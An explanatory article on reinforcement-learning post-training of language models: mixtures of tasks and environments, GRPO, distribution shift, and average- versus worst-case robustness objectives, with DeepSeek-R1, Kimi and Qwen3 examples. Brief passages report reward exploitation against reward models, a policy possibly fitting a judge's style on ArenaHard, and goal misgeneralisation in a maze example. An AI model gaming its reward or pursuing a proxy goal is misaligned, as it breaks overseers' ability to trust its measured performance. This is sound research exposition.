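# Task and environment diversity in reinforcement learning for language models, and the robustness it gives

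## How reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks and environments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the trainer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. All training after that is called post-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a standard order for post-training: supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, then reinforcement learning, then distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher model.

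For some years the tasks were mostly math and short programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Since 2025 developers have added thousands of simulated environments, including code repositories, websites and office software. Several developers say this breadth makes their models general or robust. Judging that claim requires knowing what the training rewards. Following one task from start to finish introduces most of the terms.

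### One coding task from prompt to score

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to fix bugs in real Python projects. They printed one of the tasks in full. In it, a user of DeepChem, a software library for machine learning in chemistry, noticed that after a script deleted the first of a dataset's ten rows, the function that returns the dataset's size still returned ten instead of nine.

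A task is one problem with a goal, and the model receives it as a prompt. In this example, the prompt contains the user's bug report. The environment is the system in which the model acts. Here it consists of a sandboxed copy of the DeepChem code from before the repair, the commands that run there, the output they return, and the reward at the end. Many tasks can share an environment. For example, fixing a second bug in the same copy of the library would be another task in the same environment.

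The scaffold, which many authors call a harness, sits between the model and the environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) defines it as the prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic around the model. In the DeepChem task, the scaffold offers ordinary command-line tools and a few special commands for opening, searching and editing files. Each turn must contain some reasoning and exactly one command, and a turn with two commands produces an error. Before any training, the model solved only about 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug repairs, mainly because it followed the instructions poorly and wrote badly formed commands. Golubev and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 6,548 of its own successful attempts, which raised the figure to about 20%. At this stage the model was partly learning to use the interface rather than to repair software.

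The policy is the model under training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given everything that has appeared so far in the attempt. A command is a string of tokens. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. The scaffold's instructions suggest that the model look around the repository, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the code, rerun the script, think about edge cases, and then submit. A rollout could take up to 40 turns in the first stage of training and up to 80 in the second.

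After the rollout ends, the verifier scores it. The DeepChem task has one test, which builds a ten-row dataset, deletes a row and checks that the reported size is nine. The test fails on the original code and passes once the bug is correctly repaired; the reference repair adds a single line. Tasks of this type usually have two lists of tests, "fail-to-pass" tests for the bug itself and "pass-to-pass" tests for functions that already worked and must keep working. *SWE-World* (2026) gives a rollout a reward of 1 only if every test in both lists passes, and its verifier is a language model that predicts the test results instead of running the tests. The DeepChem task has an empty pass-to-pass list, so a repair that broke another part of the library could still receive the full reward.

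Golubev and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, minus a penalty for long rollouts. The penalty starts after ten turns and grows to 1 at the turn limit. With a limit of 40 turns, a correct repair submitted on turn 25 earns 0.5.

### Expected reward over a training mixture

Developers train on a mixture, meaning a set of tasks and environments with the share that each receives. Golubev and colleagues used 7,249 bug repairs. A general-purpose model's mixture adds mathematics, web search, customer service and much else. The usual objective is the expected reward over that mixture. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the training method described below, writes it as an average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, use the same form for agents: draw a task, let the policy attempt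 it, add up the reward, and look for the policy with the highest average. Grouped by environment, the objective is

J(π) = w₁S₁(π) + w₂S₂(π) + … + wₙSₙ(π)

where π is the policy, Sᵢ(π) is its mean reward on tasks from environment i, and wᵢ is that environment's share of the mixture. The shares add up to 1.

Each environment's share of the training mixture can change which policy training favours. Suppose that coding tasks make up 80% of a mixture and online shopping 20%. Policy A succeeds on 70% of the coding tasks and 20% of the shopping tasks, while policy B succeeds on 55% of both. A's expected reward is 0.60 and B's is 0.55, so training favours A. With equal shares, A's expected reward falls to 0.45 and B's stays at 0.55, so training favours B. At 80 to 20, a gain of one percentage point in coding offsets a loss of up to four points in shopping. Unlike a worst-case objective, the formula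 sets no minimum for any single environment.

The shares of different tasks can also change during training. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes training that adjusts the supply of tasks to the model's current ability. This keeps the tasks at a useful difficulty, but it also changes the objective during the run.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

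The average reward is a single number, and the trainer still has to work out which tokens to make more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, does this by comparison. The model attempts the same task several times, and these attempts form a rollout group. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

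The trainer raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, uses a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the mean reward of the group of rollouts instead, so it doesn't need the second model. The complete objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises distance from a reference model.

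If two of eight rollouts of the DeepChem task succeed, the mean reward, ignoring the length penalty, is 2/8 = 0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for rewards of 0 and 1 as √(k(G−k))/G, where k is the number of successes among G rollouts. Here it is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token in a successful rollout receives the same advantage of 1.73, whether it belongs to the line that fixed the bug or to a pointless search ten turns earlier.

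If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal (some implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). For a task that the policy solves with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G rollouts is p^G + (1−p)^G. With eight rollouts, the chance is 10% for a task solved 25% of the time and 66% for a task solved 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with solve rates measured over 64 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. At groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and at groups of 64, 17% still would. These figures are for one fixed model, and the proportion changes during training as the policy masters some of the problems.

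A length penalty like the one above breaks ties between failures of different lengths, but only by favouring the shorter ones. *DAPO* (2025), which extends GRPO, uses the more common solution. Its trainer discards tasks on which all rollouts have the same result and keeps sampling until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results.

All this separates the mixture on paper from the mixture that changes the model. An environment may hold a tenth of the tasks and contribute nothing, because the policy never succeeds there. Liu and colleagues met this case in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, where an 8-billion-parameter model stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning. They had to fine-tune it on expert demonstrations before rewards could teach it anything. In such an environment, plain GRPO with success-only rewards cannot lift performance from the environment's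 own rollouts; any improvement has to come from skills learned elsewhere or from another form of training. (The division by the standard deviation also alters how much hard and easy tasks count.)

### Five kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model is trained in and those it is used in. A shopping assistant trained on one simulated web shop can illustrate the five kinds that matter here.

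The mildest kind of generalisation is to a new task in a known environment. For example, a customer might ask an assistant that has practised buying shoes to buy a kettle from the same shop. Developers test for this by holding back some of an environment's tasks from training. Liu and colleagues also count a move from Amazon to eBay as this kind because the range of tasks is similar, but the pages and buttons differ, so it could equally count as a changed interface.

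A new environment is a larger change than a new task, because the tools, states and goals all differ. A shopping assistant might have to solve mathematics problems, as in Liu and colleagues' example, or manage a calendar. They observe that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from new tasks in familiar environments. In their preliminary experiments, scores in held-out environments fell as training went on, while scores in the training environment rose.

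The interface can also change while the task stays the same. The shop might move its "buy" button into a menu, or an update might rename the arguments of the assistant's search tool. Results from software agents give some idea of how much the interface matters. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%, so newer models seem less sensitive to the scaffold, though this range mixes two models. Part of any such gap also reflects the quality of the scaffold, since a good one does some of the task itself.

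Tools and users can be unpredictable. The shop's search may time out, a pop-up may cover the page, or the customer may change her mind about the colour halfway through. In *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) count users and other agents as part of the environment. They attribute the brittleness of earlier computer-use agents to idealised settings that lacked pop-ups, near-identical buttons and varied layouts.

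Finally, the frequencies of known tasks can change. After Christmas, customers send back gifts, and returns grow from 5% to 40% of requests. If the assistant completes 90% of purchases and 30% of returns, its average drops from 87% to 66%, even though the policy hasn't changed and no request is unfamiliar. The low success rate on returns had little effect on the average when returns were rare.

### Averages over repeated attempts

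Because a policy samples its tokens, one attempt per task gives a noisy score. Papers often summarize repeated attempts with avg@k or pass@k. Avg@k is the mean score over k attempts at each task, averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the group of eight with two successes, avg@8 is 0.25 and pass@8 is 1. If a policy solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, avg@k has expected value p for any k, while pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, which increases with k.

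The gap between an agent's average success rate and its pass@10, the share of tasks it solves at least once in ten attempts, shows how evenly its successes are spread across tasks. After training, Golubev and colleagues' agent averaged 39.0% over ten runs on SWE-bench Verified, with a pass@10 of 58.4%. If the agent had a 39% chance of solving each task, ten independent attempts would have solved more than 99% of the tasks at least once. Instead, it failed all ten attempts on about 42% of the tasks and succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the rest.

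Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate without reducing the share of tasks it fails on every attempt. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the most common answer among several attempts but not pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. This suggested that training had made the model produce more often the solutions it could already find. In multi-turn coding, Golubev and colleagues found that pass@k can rise too. Their first stage of reinforcement learning, with the context length held constant, raised the average success rate from 20.5% to 35.7% and pass@10 from 43.0% to 54.6%, which left about 45% of tasks unsolved after ten attempts.

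Their mixture contained only one kind of work. A broader mixture adds terms to the expected reward, and the policy may improve on many of them together, but training still maximises a weighted mean. That mean can rise while performance in one environment, on one interface or on one kind of customer request stays the same or gets worse. Does broader training raise only the mean, or also the floor, meaning the model's lowest performance across all the conditions it will meet?

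## Average-case and worst-case robustness

A policy is robust in the average case if its mean performance is good over a stated range of conditions, and robust in the worst case if its performance stays above a set minimum in every condition in that range. One policy can have a higher mean than another but a lower worst-case performance, so the two criteria can rank the same policies differently.

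### Three families of environments

Suppose a developer trains on three families of environments, A, B and C, and measures success in each separately. Two training runs end with these results:

| Family | Share of the mixture | Policy 1 succeeds | Policy 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 82% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 75% |

Policy 1 averages 0.6 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 86.0%, and policy 2 averages 83.1%. A developer who wants the best average should pick policy 1, but one who cares most about the worst case should pick policy 2, because its lowest score is 75% and policy 1's is 20%.

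The averages hold only for the assumed shares of A, B and C. If users want C 50% of the time, A 30% and B 20%, policy 1's average drops to 56.5% and policy 2's only to 79.4%. A much smaller change is enough to put policy 2 ahead. With A and B kept at a ratio of two to one, policy 1 leads by 9.3 points on those two together and trails by 55 points on C, so the averages are equal when C's share is 9.3/(9.3 + 55), or about 14.5%. Above that share, policy 2 is better on average too.

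Choosing an objective therefore means choosing which changes to prepare for. The uncertainty set defines those changes exactly, as the range of conditions over which a worst-case objective measures a policy's worst performance. The ordinary objective, J(π) = w₁S₁(π) + … + wₙSₙ(π), has an uncertainty set containing only the training mixture.

### The worst environment group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, enlarges the set to every possible mixture of the groups. Write Fᵢ(π) = 1 − Sᵢ(π) for the failure rate in group i. The objective is

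min over π of max over q of [q₁F₁(π) + … + qₙFₙ(π)]

where the weights q are at least zero and add up to 1. For each policy, find the weights that give the highest mean failure rate, then choose the policy for which that highest rate is lowest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, note that this reduces to the maximum over the groups. A weighted mean can't exceed its largest term, so the worst weights put everything on the worst group. In the example that is C for both policies, with failure rates of 80% and 25%. The training shares of 60, 30 and 10% have dropped out of the calculation.

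Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, write the same formula for language models, with a training loss in place of the failure rate. They warn that a group in group DRO contains many prompts, unlike a rollout group in GRPO, which comes from a single prompt. They group prompts by how difficult they are for the current model, so prompts move between groups as the model learns. A minimum score for every group of this kind doesn't guarantee that minimum in every environment. If the hardest group mixes coding and shopping tasks, its average score can be reasonable even when the model does very poorly on the shopping tasks.

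Group DRO's set also includes some unlikely futures, such as a month in which every request comes from C. A developer may not want to give up three points of average performance to prepare for that.

### What a high average guarantees

An average does say something about each group. Let f be the mean failure rate and p the share of one group, whose own failure rate is F. The group contributes p × F to the mean and the other groups contribute at least zero, so p × F is at most f. Hence

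F ≤ f / p

If the mean failure rate is 5%, a group that makes up half of the mixture fails at most 10% of the time, and a group that makes up a tenth fails at most 50% of the time. A group that makes up 5% or less of the mixture could fail every time.

Broad mixtures can consist entirely of such small groups. If 1,800 environments have equal shares and the mean failure rate is 5%, the bound for each environment is 5% × 1,800, or 9,000%, which is no constraint. The policy could fail every task in 90 environments and none in the other 1,710. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 20% in every environment from the mean alone, the developer would need a mean of about 0.011%. Adding environments weakens the bound that a given mean puts on each one, even if the policy improves in all of them.

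A related problem arises because training never finds the exact optimum. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in nearly all the training mazes, so going to the corner earns almost as much as going to the cheese. If returns range from 0 to 1, failing completely in the remaining mazes lowers the average return by at most their share of the total. The paper's first theorem follows from this. If that share is no larger than the margin by which training misses the best average, some policy within that margin always goes to the corner. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a policy. In the mixture of 1,800 environments, a policy could fail completely in 18 and still be within one percentage point of the best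 average.

The average also limits how much the failure rate can rise when some conditions become more common. Suppose that the policy's failure rate in each condition stays fixed and that no condition becomes more than k times as common as in training. Each condition's contribution to the mean then grows at most k-fold, so the mean failure rate rises to at most k times its training value. For example, if no condition becomes more than five times as common, a failure rate of 2% can rise to at most 10%. It reaches 10% only if all the failures occur in conditions that become five times as common.

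This guarantee can quickly become uninformative. When return requests to the shopping assistant became eight times as common after Christmas, its earlier failure rate of 13% gave an upper bound of 104%, and its actual failure rate rose to 34%.

### Conditional value at risk

The limit on how common a condition can become leads to an objective between the average and the worst group. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean result over the worst stated fraction of cases. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define it for a cost Z and a fraction α as

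CVaR_α(Z) = min over c of { c + E[max(Z − c, 0)] / α }

The best c is the value of Z that separates the worst fraction α of cases from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which those worst cases exceed it. For a policy, Z can be the failure rate, and the training objective would be to minimize CVaR.

Chow and colleagues also give an equivalent form with an explicit uncertainty set, in which CVaR is the highest expected cost under any reweighting that makes no case more than 1/α times as likely. An α of 20% allows a fivefold increase, as in the bound above. CVaR equals the average at α = 1, where no reweighting is possible, and approaches the single worst outcome as α approaches zero.

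*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) arrives at the same quantity, CVaR, by measuring a model's performance on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data. The result depends on what counts as a case. If a case is one rollout, which passes or fails, then a policy with a 2% failure rate has all its failures in its worst 20% of cases, so its CVaR is 2/20, or 10%, which equals the bound. If a case is a whole environment with its own failure rate, CVaR is usually lower, because the policy may fail only sometimes in each environment, so its failures can be spread beyond the worst 20% of environments.

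If each of the three families is treated as a unit, the worst 20% consists of all of C and an equal amount of B. Policy 1 fails on 45% of that 20%, and policy 2 fails on 21.5%. Policy 2 has the lower CVaR at every α below 71%, so it is the safer choice if the developer allows for families becoming more than about 1.4 times as common.

Li, Namkoong and Xia propose the reverse calculation, which sets the highest acceptable loss and finds the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case still meets it. If the developer can accept a 20% failure rate, policy 2 meets that limit on every subpopulation that makes up at least 35% of the mixture, while policy 1 does so only for subpopulations that make up at least 60%.

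### Minimax regret

Worst-case scores can be misleading when some environments are nearly impossible. Suppose a fourth family, D, has a faulty verifier that rejects most correct answers, so no policy can score above 10%. Policy 1 scores 10% there and policy 2 scores 8%. Group DRO now selects policy 1 because its worst score is two points higher, even though it scores 55 points lower than policy 2 in C.

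Regret corrects for this by comparing the policy with the best that any policy could do in the same environment:

min over π of max over i of [Bᵢ − Sᵢ(π)]

where Bᵢ is the highest success rate attainable in environment i. The uncertainty set is the same as for group DRO. Suppose the attainable rates are 96, 92, 80 and 10%. Policy 1's regrets are then 1, 2, 60 and 0 points, and policy 2's are 11, 10, 5 and 2. The largest are 60 and 11, so minimax regret selects policy 2.

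Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, encountered the impossible case when they trained an adversary to generate mazes for an agent. An adversary trained to lower the agent's score could easily do so by walling off the goal, but one trained to raise regret received no reward for an unsolvable maze. The paper traces the objectives to older rules for decisions under ignorance: random environments correspond to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the worst-case score to Wald's maximin, and worst-case regret to Savage's minimax regret. It also proves that if rewards clearly separate success from failure, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects such a policy.

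Noise causes a milder form of the problem. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) constructs two data distributions, one without noise and one with a lot of noise. Ordinary worst-case optimization concentrates on the noisy distribution, where much of the loss is unavoidable. Its worst regret is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for a method that minimizes the worst regret. On a given distribution, though, either method can do better.

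In the example of the mouse in the maze, minimizing the worst-case regret prevents the failure that optimizing the average allows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem applies when a policy's worst regret is within a small margin of the minimum. Its return is then within the same margin of the best attainable under every distribution over the specified mazes. The basic version assumes that the policy can see the whole maze, and a modified bound covers partial views. The result also depends on the reward being correct in the rare mazes.

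The main practical difficulty is that Bᵢ is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training a second agent in the same mazes and comparing the two agents' scores. A comparison model gives a similar estimate for software repair or customer service, where nobody knows the highest attainable success rate, but the estimate will miss regret on solvable tasks that both models fail.

### Changes in how an environment responds

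The objectives so far reweight environments whose behaviour stays fixed. Robust Markov decision processes deal with changes in the environment itself, such as a search tool starting to time out more often.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action. People usually estimate these probabilities from limited data, and the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in them. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, responded by working with a set of plausible probabilities instead of one estimate. In the notation of Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the objective is

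sup over π of inf over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

where R is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, and 𝒫 is the uncertainty set. The terms "sup" and "inf" are the mathematician's versions of maximum and minimum. One can read the formula as a game in which the developer picks a policy and an opponent then picks the transition probabilities that hurt it most.

Suppose an agent can look up a fact through live search or in a stored copy. Live search gives a correct answer 95% of the time when it doesn't time out. The stored copy never times out and gives a correct answer 80% of the time. In training, live search times out on 2% of calls, so it succeeds 93.1% of the time and is the better choice. If the uncertainty set covers timeout rates from 0 to 20%, the robust choice is the stored copy, because live search succeeds only 76% of the time at the 20% rate. If the developer instead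 draws the timeout rate uniformly from that range during training, live search succeeds 85.5% of the time on average and is again the better choice. Training on random variation over a range can therefore lead to a different policy than optimizing for the worst point in that range.

An agent that learns from what it observes can be more robust than one that doesn't. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible worlds. In each round the agent takes one of two actions, and the world determines which one is always rewarded. A policy that ignores the past can guarantee at most a 50% chance of reward in each round. A policy that guesses at random in the first round, then switches if it gets no reward, is right in every later round. Over ten rounds without discounting, its expected total is 9.5 rewards, compared with 5 for the policy that ignores the past. A language-model agent has the history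 of its rollout in its context, so it could in principle learn to be robust in this way.

Whether such learning helps depends on the uncertainty set. Iyengar's results rest on an assumption called rectangularity: the opponent's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices anywhere else or later on. The worst case can then be worked out one step at a time with a robust version of the Bellman equation,

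V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E[r + V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the best guaranteed reward from state s onward, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Under this assumption, though, the agent can't use a recent timeout to predict which probabilities the opponent will choose next, and the opponent can choose the worst ones at every step.

Chow and colleagues describe a more limited opponent, with a single budget for the whole rollout. With a budget of 5, it can multiply the probability of an unlucky transition by 5 once, or by about 2.2 at each of two steps, as long as the product of the multipliers along any path is at most 5. They prove that the highest expected loss this opponent can cause equals CVaR at α = 1/5. CVaR therefore covers both changes in how often conditions occur and a limited amount of bad luck within a rollout.

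No one can solve the robust Bellman equation exactly for a model whose states are long transcripts. It is still useful for language models because anyone who uses it to claim robustness must specify precisely which tools may malfunction, how often, and whether they can do so repeatedly.

### When the average and the floor agree

If one policy does at least as well as every other in each environment, it has the highest average score, however the environments are weighted, and the highest worst-case score. If training finds this policy, the choice between average-case and worst-case objectives doesn't matter. Sagawa and colleagues point out the simplest case, a model with zero training loss. But such a model is guaranteed to be best on both measures only for the training examples. One of their image classifiers reached 100% training accuracy in every group, then scored 97.3% on average and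 60.0% in the worst group on new images.

Average-case and worst-case objectives can favor different policies when a model's capacity is limited. If a model of a given size can't reach both 95% on A and 75% on C, it must do worse on at least one of them, and the average-case objective weights the losses by the shares of A and C. Policies 1 and 2 could be two outcomes of such a trade-off.

Conflicting demands have the same effect on models of any size. Suppose one company wants its assistant to refund small purchases at once, another wants it to ask a manager, and nothing in the prompt shows which company is asking. If the first company supplies 90% of the tasks, a policy that always refunds at once scores 90% on average but 0% at the second company. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal odds scores 50% at both companies. No policy has a higher worst-case score, but the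 average is 40 points lower. Naming the company in the prompt would remove the conflict, and so would giving the agent an easy way to find out.

A model might also be able to master both A and C but learn C more slowly, so that C is still at 20% when the compute runs out. Extra weight on C may then help, as long as some attempts succeed. If none do, as in SciWorld, GRPO's advantages stay at zero whatever the weight, and a worst-case objective would keep adding weight to an environment from which the model learns nothing.

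Choosing each task's share of the training data well is not always enough to get the best worst-case performance. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in convex problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, the model with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest average loss under some weighting of the data. Neural networks don't meet this condition. The same paper gives a counterexample with two data points, in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6 but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even where good weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the worst-case problem. A later section covers experiments that adjust the weights during training.

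### Conditions outside the uncertainty set

A worst-case objective covers more conditions than an average does, but only conditions that someone has specified. If a family E never appears in training, its success rate isn't part of the average, and no choice of group weights can include it. The average, group DRO, CVaR and regret over the known families therefore can't distinguish two policies with the same scores on A, B and C, even if one solves every task in E and the other solves none.

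Making the set of environments unlimited doesn't solve the problem. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) compare average-case and worst-case objectives over all possible domains, their term for sources of data such as different hospitals or cameras. They note that the worst-case problem over all domains can't be solved with data from only some of them, unless one restricts how the domains may differ. An unrestricted set always contains an environment where the right action is the opposite of what the model learned.

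They restrict the problem by assuming that training and test domains are independent draws from one common source. They then look for a model that does well on a chosen fraction of draws, for example one whose failure rate stays below some limit in 90% of new environments. This criterion uses a quantile, so unlike CVaR it does not depend on how badly the model does in the remaining 10%.

Under the same assumption, tests on held-out environments can support a claim about new ones, though a weaker claim than a guaranteed minimum score. Suppose a policy reaches a required score in all of 30 randomly drawn held-out environments, with each score measured precisely. If the policy fell below the requirement in 10% of the environments at the source, it would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time. Passing all 30 is therefore decent evidence that it falls below the requirement in fewer than 10% of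 them. It doesn't show that the policy would pass in all of them, and it isn't evidence about environments from another source.

### Three claims about breadth

The statement that training on many tasks and environments makes a model robust can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim about diversity is that training on more environments should raise a model's mean score on new environments from the same source, such as those a developer generated with the same pipeline but held out of training. Expected reward is a sensible objective here if the training environments are a fair sample of what the pipeline produces. Testing the claim requires comparing the model's mean score on held-out environments with that of a model given the same amount of training on fewer environments.

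A stronger claim is that breadth keeps performance above some minimum in every group in training. Testing this claim requires the lowest group score, because the average can be high even when a small group scores poorly. Measuring the lowest score reliably takes many attempts per group. If a policy has a true success rate of 95% in each of 1,800 environments, and the developer tests each environment with ten independent tasks, about 21 environments will show a success rate of 70% or less by chance.

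The most ambitious claim is that breadth keeps performance above some minimum even outside the trained groups, in environments built by other people, with unfamiliar interfaces and tools that fail in new ways. None of the objectives above implies this. The model would need to have learned something that transfers, such as checking a tool's output before relying on it. A test of the claim would have to specify the range of new conditions and report the lowest score in that range. A better average across unfamiliar benchmarks would be encouraging, but it would not rule out an environment like C.

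## Breadth of tasks in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reasoning models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba released in the first half of 2025 learned to do this mostly from questions with a single scored answer, in subjects such as mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model usually receives one prompt and writes one response, which a verifier scores. Task diversity here means variety in subjects and kinds of answer, which may be a number, a program, a choice among options or an essay.

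A large set of prompts isn't necessarily diverse. Adding ten thousand geometry problems samples one term of the expected-reward formula more thoroughly, while adding logic puzzles introduces a new term. Environments can also vary while the task hardly does, as when an agent books the same flight on fifty airlines' websites. A single-answer question has almost no environment, because it involves no tools that might time out or customers who might change their minds. Task diversity of this kind can therefore prepare a model for new questions and for changes in how often each subject comes up, but it gives no practice with unreliable tools or unfamiliar controls.

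### What the developers mixed

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list five types of data for reinforcement learning:

| Data type | Prompts | Answer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Number, expression or equation | Match with the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | Program or bug repair | Test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Match with the correct option |
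| Logic | 15,000 | Option or number | Automatic check of the answer |
| General | 66,000 | Free text | Two reward models, for helpfulness and harmlessness |

They also mention 8,000 bug repairs and 12,000 safety questions, but it is unclear whether the totals include them. They left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct.

DeepSeek introduced this breadth in stages. Its first model, R1-Zero, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning on reasoning questions. It became strong at mathematics but stayed weak at writing and open-ended questions, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the narrow training. For R1, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model on thousands of worked examples, ran reinforcement learning on reasoning, fine-tuned again on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning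 on reasoning and general questions. That round lasted 1,700 steps, but general questions were used only in the last 400 because longer training against the reward models could lead to reward exploitation. General questions are 45% of the prompts in the table but appeared in less than a quarter of the round's steps, so the prompt counts don't give the weights w in the objective.

Moonshot AI was stricter about which questions it would use. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, set three criteria for a prompt set: it should cover many disciplines, include a balanced range of difficulty, and have answers that a verifier can judge reliably. They excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. DeepSeek kept 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, and GRPO shows why that carries a risk. R1's trainer sampled 16 rollouts per question. If the model guesses at random among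 four options, the chance that at least one of the 16 is right is 99%, and training then reinforces any bad reasoning behind the lucky guess. Adding a subject through multiple-choice questions can broaden the mixture while making its rewards less informative. (Kimi k1.5 also samples problems according to how often the model fails them, a method that a later section covers.)

Alibaba's Qwen team used far fewer reasoning questions. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 3,995 question-verifier pairs. The questions had to be new to the model, learnable, as hard as possible and spread over many sub-domains. In 170 training steps on this set, their largest model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1%. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to answer with or without visible reasoning. A last stage,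 which they call general reinforcement learning, covered more than 20 kinds of task, such as following detailed instructions, keeping to a format, answering from retrieved documents and calling tools. Rule-based verifiers scored some of these tasks. For others, a language model compared the response with a reference answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored it. The tool tasks let the model act over several turns and see real results, so they were partly the kind of environment training that later Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models took much further.

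The three teams describe the benefit of breadth differently. Du and colleagues link a well-built prompt set to "robust reasoning". Guo and colleagues say that combining rewards and varied prompts produced a model that reasons well and is helpful and harmless. Yang and colleagues wanted broader capabilities and more stability "across diverse scenarios". These statements don't define a range of conditions or a minimum score, so they can't be read as claims about worst-case performance.

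### Scores before and after the broader stages

Both DeepSeek and Qwen published scores from successive stages of training, which show what changed when the mixture of tasks widened. In R1's last round, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6%, and the score on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The score on AIME, a mathematics competition, went from 78.1 to 79.8%. Adding general questions evidently didn't ruin the model's mathematics, though the mixture still included reasoning questions.

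The large gains were in the areas that the new rewards targeted. To train the reward model for helpfulness, Guo and colleagues had another model compare pairs of answers using ArenaHard's prompt format. Part of the ArenaHard gain may therefore come from the policy learning to write answers that score well under that style of judging.

The final R1 is worse than R1-Zero on some hard tests. It scored 78.8% on China's national mathematics olympiad, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.8%. The olympiad score had already dropped to 58.0% after the first fine-tuning on worked examples and partly recovered in the later stages, so breadth does not seem to explain the lower score.

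Qwen's scores show a similar trade-off more directly. They are for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with visible reasoning turned on:

| Test | After reasoning RL | After fine-tuning for two modes | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Qwen's own test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Open-ended answers (Arena-Hard) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
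| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

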